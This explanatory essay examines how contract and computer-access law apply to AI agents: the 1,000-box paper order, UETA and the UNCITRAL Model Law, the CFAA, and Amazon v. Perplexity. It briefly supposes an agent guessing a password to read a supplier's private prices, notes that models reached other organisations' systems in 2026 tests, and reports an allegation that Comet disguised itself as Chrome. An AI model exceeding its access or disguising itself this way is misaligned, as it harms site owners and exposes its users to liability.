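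Some scholars have proposed applying the rules on authority to programs anyway. The result would often be the same, because a supplier cannot see the instructions a customer gave its software and could fairly assume the software was allowed to place the order.

### A thousand boxes of paper

If the customer asks the office agent for 10 boxes of paper at $40 each and the agent orders 1,000, the bill is $40,000 instead of $400.

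The order almost certainly binds the customer. Under UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which the drafters say includes the acts of the person's electronic agent. They also attribute the record to the person "operating or programing the machine", which assumes that one business does both. Here the customer operates the agent, but the agent's seller and the model's developer programmed it. The record is still most naturally attributed to the customer, because the drafters describe a program as the tool of the person who uses it. Whether the customer can recover the loss from the agent's seller depends on their contract.

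Whether the customer can undo the order depends on how the mistake happened. Section 10 of UETA has two special rules and leaves all other cases to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

| What happened | Rule | Can the customer cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer personally typed 1,000 into the supplier's automated site, which gave no chance to correct it | Section 10(2) | Yes, after promptly telling the supplier, offering the paper back and using none of it |
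| The agent ordered 1,000, and the supplier skipped an agreed check that would have caught the error | Section 10(1) | Yes, if the customer's side followed the agreed procedure |
| The agent ordered 1,000, and there was no agreed check | Law of mistake | Sometimes |
| The customer mistakenly told its own agent to order 1,000 | Law of mistake | Sometimes |

The first rule in the table protects only people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and it gives online shops a reason to add a confirmation page. When the office agent makes the error, the drafters call it a "system error", and section 10(2) does not apply. A confirmation page might not help, because an agent that has misread the request could confirm the wrong number.

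Under the general American law of mistake, a party that alone made a serious mistake can usually cancel the contract only if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. If a customer that normally buys 10 boxes a month orders more than eight years' supply through an AI agent, a clerk who reads the order should suspect a mistake. A wholesaler with no record of the customer might have no reason to suspect one. A court could also decide that the customer accepted the risk by letting the agent spend without a limit.

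### Programs that nobody can predict

These rules assumed that programs were predictable. UETA's drafters wrote that they had in mind an agent limited to its "preset programming". They foresaw that artificial intelligence might let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition of an agent accordingly. But they did not say how the rest of the Act should change.

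The objection is that no one programmed the office agent to order 1,000 boxes. The customer wrote a request in ordinary English, and the same request might produce an order for 10 boxes the next time. If the intention behind a contract comes from the programming, it is hard to find any intention to buy 1,000 boxes.

Contract scholars often reply that courts judge agreement by outward conduct. The supplier received an order in the customer's name and could reasonably take it seriously, whatever happened inside the software. The customer also chose to use the agent, benefits from it and can set a spending limit. This seems a good answer to whether a contract exists, because the supplier has no better way to tell what the customer wants. It is less helpful in the law of mistake, where the court has to ask what somebody knew.

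In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading company's program sold cryptocurrency at roughly 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that they were an obvious mistake. The Court of Appeal considered what the program's writer had known, found that he had not known of any mistake, and ruled against the exchange. The one dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the prices.

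The majority relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The programmer's knowledge is a much poorer guide to an AI agent, whose developers may never have heard of the supplier, but the dissenting judge's question would still be usable.

In July 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact as their own law. It covers any computer system that can act without "necessary" human review, including unpredictable, non-deterministic systems. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the word "necessary" keeps a system in the category even if a person oversees it, so a company cannot take its system out of the category just by adding an approval button. UNCITRAL left the word "autonomous" out of the Model Law to avoid implying that such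 systems have a will of their own.

Article 7 attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. This identifies the customer as the responsible party more clearly than UETA does. The customer cannot deny responsibility solely because the result was unexpected.

Article 8 then limits what the other side can do with an unexpected action. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the supplier cannot rely on the order if both of these are true:

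- the customer could not reasonably have expected the agent to place it
- the supplier knew, or should have known, that the customer did not expect it

A regular customer's sudden order for 1,000 boxes might well meet both conditions, though a new customer's order probably would not meet the second. The rule suits AI agents better than a test based on what the programmer was thinking. But the first condition could become harder to meet as people learn that agents sometimes multiply an order by 100, because a customer could then less easily claim that it could not have expected the error.

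Businesses can also settle these questions by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft circulated in May 2026, sets out standard terms prepared in collaboration with UNCITRAL. For the paper order, a single term requiring a person to confirm any order above $1,000 would probably prevent more trouble than either statute.

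### What "without authorization" means

The CFAA raises a different problem, because a website's owner may not want the agent there. The Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access" and obtains information from it. A business can also sue if it lost at least $5,000 within a year as a result.

The Supreme Court interpreted the second phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. Although this broke his department's rules, the Court held that it did not violate the CFAA. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarises the test, people exceed their access if they enter parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as restricted files, but not if they use permitted information for an improper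 purpose.

The Court pictured access as a gate that is either up or down. It worried that a broader reading would criminalize ordinary computer use, such as checking personal email at work. But in a footnote it declined to decide whether only technical barriers can close the gate or contracts and policies can too. That matters for AI agents because many websites let customers log in but restrict in their terms what software they may use.

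In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook accounts on users' behalf after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had given permission. The court compared the users to a bank customer who lends a friend the key to a safe deposit box. If the friend arrives with a shotgun, the bank can refuse entry despite the customer's permission.

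### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI assistant. A user can ask the assistant to find and buy something on Amazon. It works in four steps, as Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes:

1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
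3. Those servers send back instructions, such as where to click.
4. The browser, still on the user's own computer, carries them out.

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon had told the company that its AI products were not welcome in the store. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, accused Perplexity of using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites and demanded that it stop. Amazon sued the next month. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint alleged that Comet identified itself to websites as Google Chrome, which made the agent look like an ordinary shopper.

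Amazon relied on *Power Ventures* to argue that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. It also said that Comet put customers' data at risk and made shopping on Amazon's site worse. It pointed out that Perplexity had compared the assistant to an efficient human shopper, which suggested that it was more than a browser.

According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity answered that an assistant acting for a user has the same permissions as the user. Perplexity compared Comet to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. It also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competing product that made Amazon's advertising less effective.

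Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the law by continuing to access Amazon's systems with AI agents after Amazon's letter. She barred Perplexity from doing so, but the Ninth Circuit put her order on hold during the appeal.

The appeal judges tried several comparisons when they heard the case in June. Judge Tung suggested the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers, according to a report on Stockopedia. Judge Hinderaker said the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

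On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win its claim. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It held that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. Perplexity's own servers never contact Amazon's. The court distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because the judges in that case had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers and focused on whether it had permission. It also applied the rule that judges should read unclear criminal laws narrowly, since Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

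On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10. The August decision therefore stands, and the case is back before the district court. No later ruling seems to have appeared by early December.

### How much depends on the wiring

Calling the assistant a tool does not settle who is responsible for the access, because a person or a company can violate the CFAA by using a tool. The court still had to decide who was using the assistant. It chose the user, who gave the instruction and owned the computer that contacted Amazon. But Perplexity's servers worked out each step, so one could also say that the user and Perplexity used it together.

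If Perplexity ran Comet on its own servers, the purchases would be identical, but Perplexity's computers would be contacting Amazon's. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might then reach a different result. A shopper would probably not notice which version of Comet they were using, and Amazon's objections would apply to both. Internet telephony raised a similar problem when the Eighth Circuit made a call's category depend on where equipment converted it.

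The ruling on California's computer crime law is harder to defend. That law covers anyone who "causes" unauthorised access, and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. Perplexity's instructions seem to cause the browser to send requests to Amazon. The court said the question was still which person had accessed the computers or caused the access, and gave the same answer as before.

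The court kept its decision narrow, writing that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, such as those on trespass or other civil wrongs.

### Whose permission and whose intention

The Ninth Circuit did not have to decide whose permission counted, because it held that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The question now is what shoppers may do under Amazon's conditions, which forbid some uses of agents. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that those conditions are addressed to Amazon's users and not to companies like Perplexity.

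A shopper who breaks Amazon's terms has probably not committed a crime if *Van Buren* means that a breach of terms is not enough, though a footnote in the decision leaves some doubt. Breach of contract is a more realistic risk. After LinkedIn failed to use the CFAA to stop the company hiQ from copying public profiles, a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000. Amazon is unlikely to sue millions of its own customers, but it could close their accounts.

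The shopper and Amazon both have a reasonable claim to decide whether the agent may use the site. The shopper owns the account, the money and the computer, while Amazon owns the servers and has to protect them from software that attacks or overloads them. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman accepts that websites need some power to refuse access, but expects them to claim more than they need. He also worries that people could break the law by accident if who may visit a site depended on its terms. Calling the agent a tool does not settle this disagreement, because a site owner can object to a tool as well as to a person.

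The CFAA's requirement that access be intentional creates a separate gap. Suppose the customer asks the office agent for the cheapest paper, and the agent guesses a password to read a supplier's private price list. Neither the customer nor the agent's seller intended this, and the law does not recognise an intention belonging to the agent. Perhaps nobody has violated the Act, even though a person who did the same thing plainly would have. The example is plausible, because several models reached other organisations' systems during tests in 2026.

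Contract law avoids this gap by assigning the agent's acts to the user, whatever the user intended. That is acceptable when the result is a bill for paper, since somebody has to bear the loss, but imprisoning an office manager because the agent guessed a password would be much harsher. A legislature could instead make the user or the agent's seller pay for the damage without making either a criminal, and require the seller to block obvious attempts to get past a login.

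Requiring agents to identify themselves would address part of the permission problem. Amazon could then tell Comet from Chrome, and customers would know when a site had refused their agent. But a shop could use that information to block any agent that finds lower prices elsewhere, so lawmakers would still have to decide which refusals the law should support.
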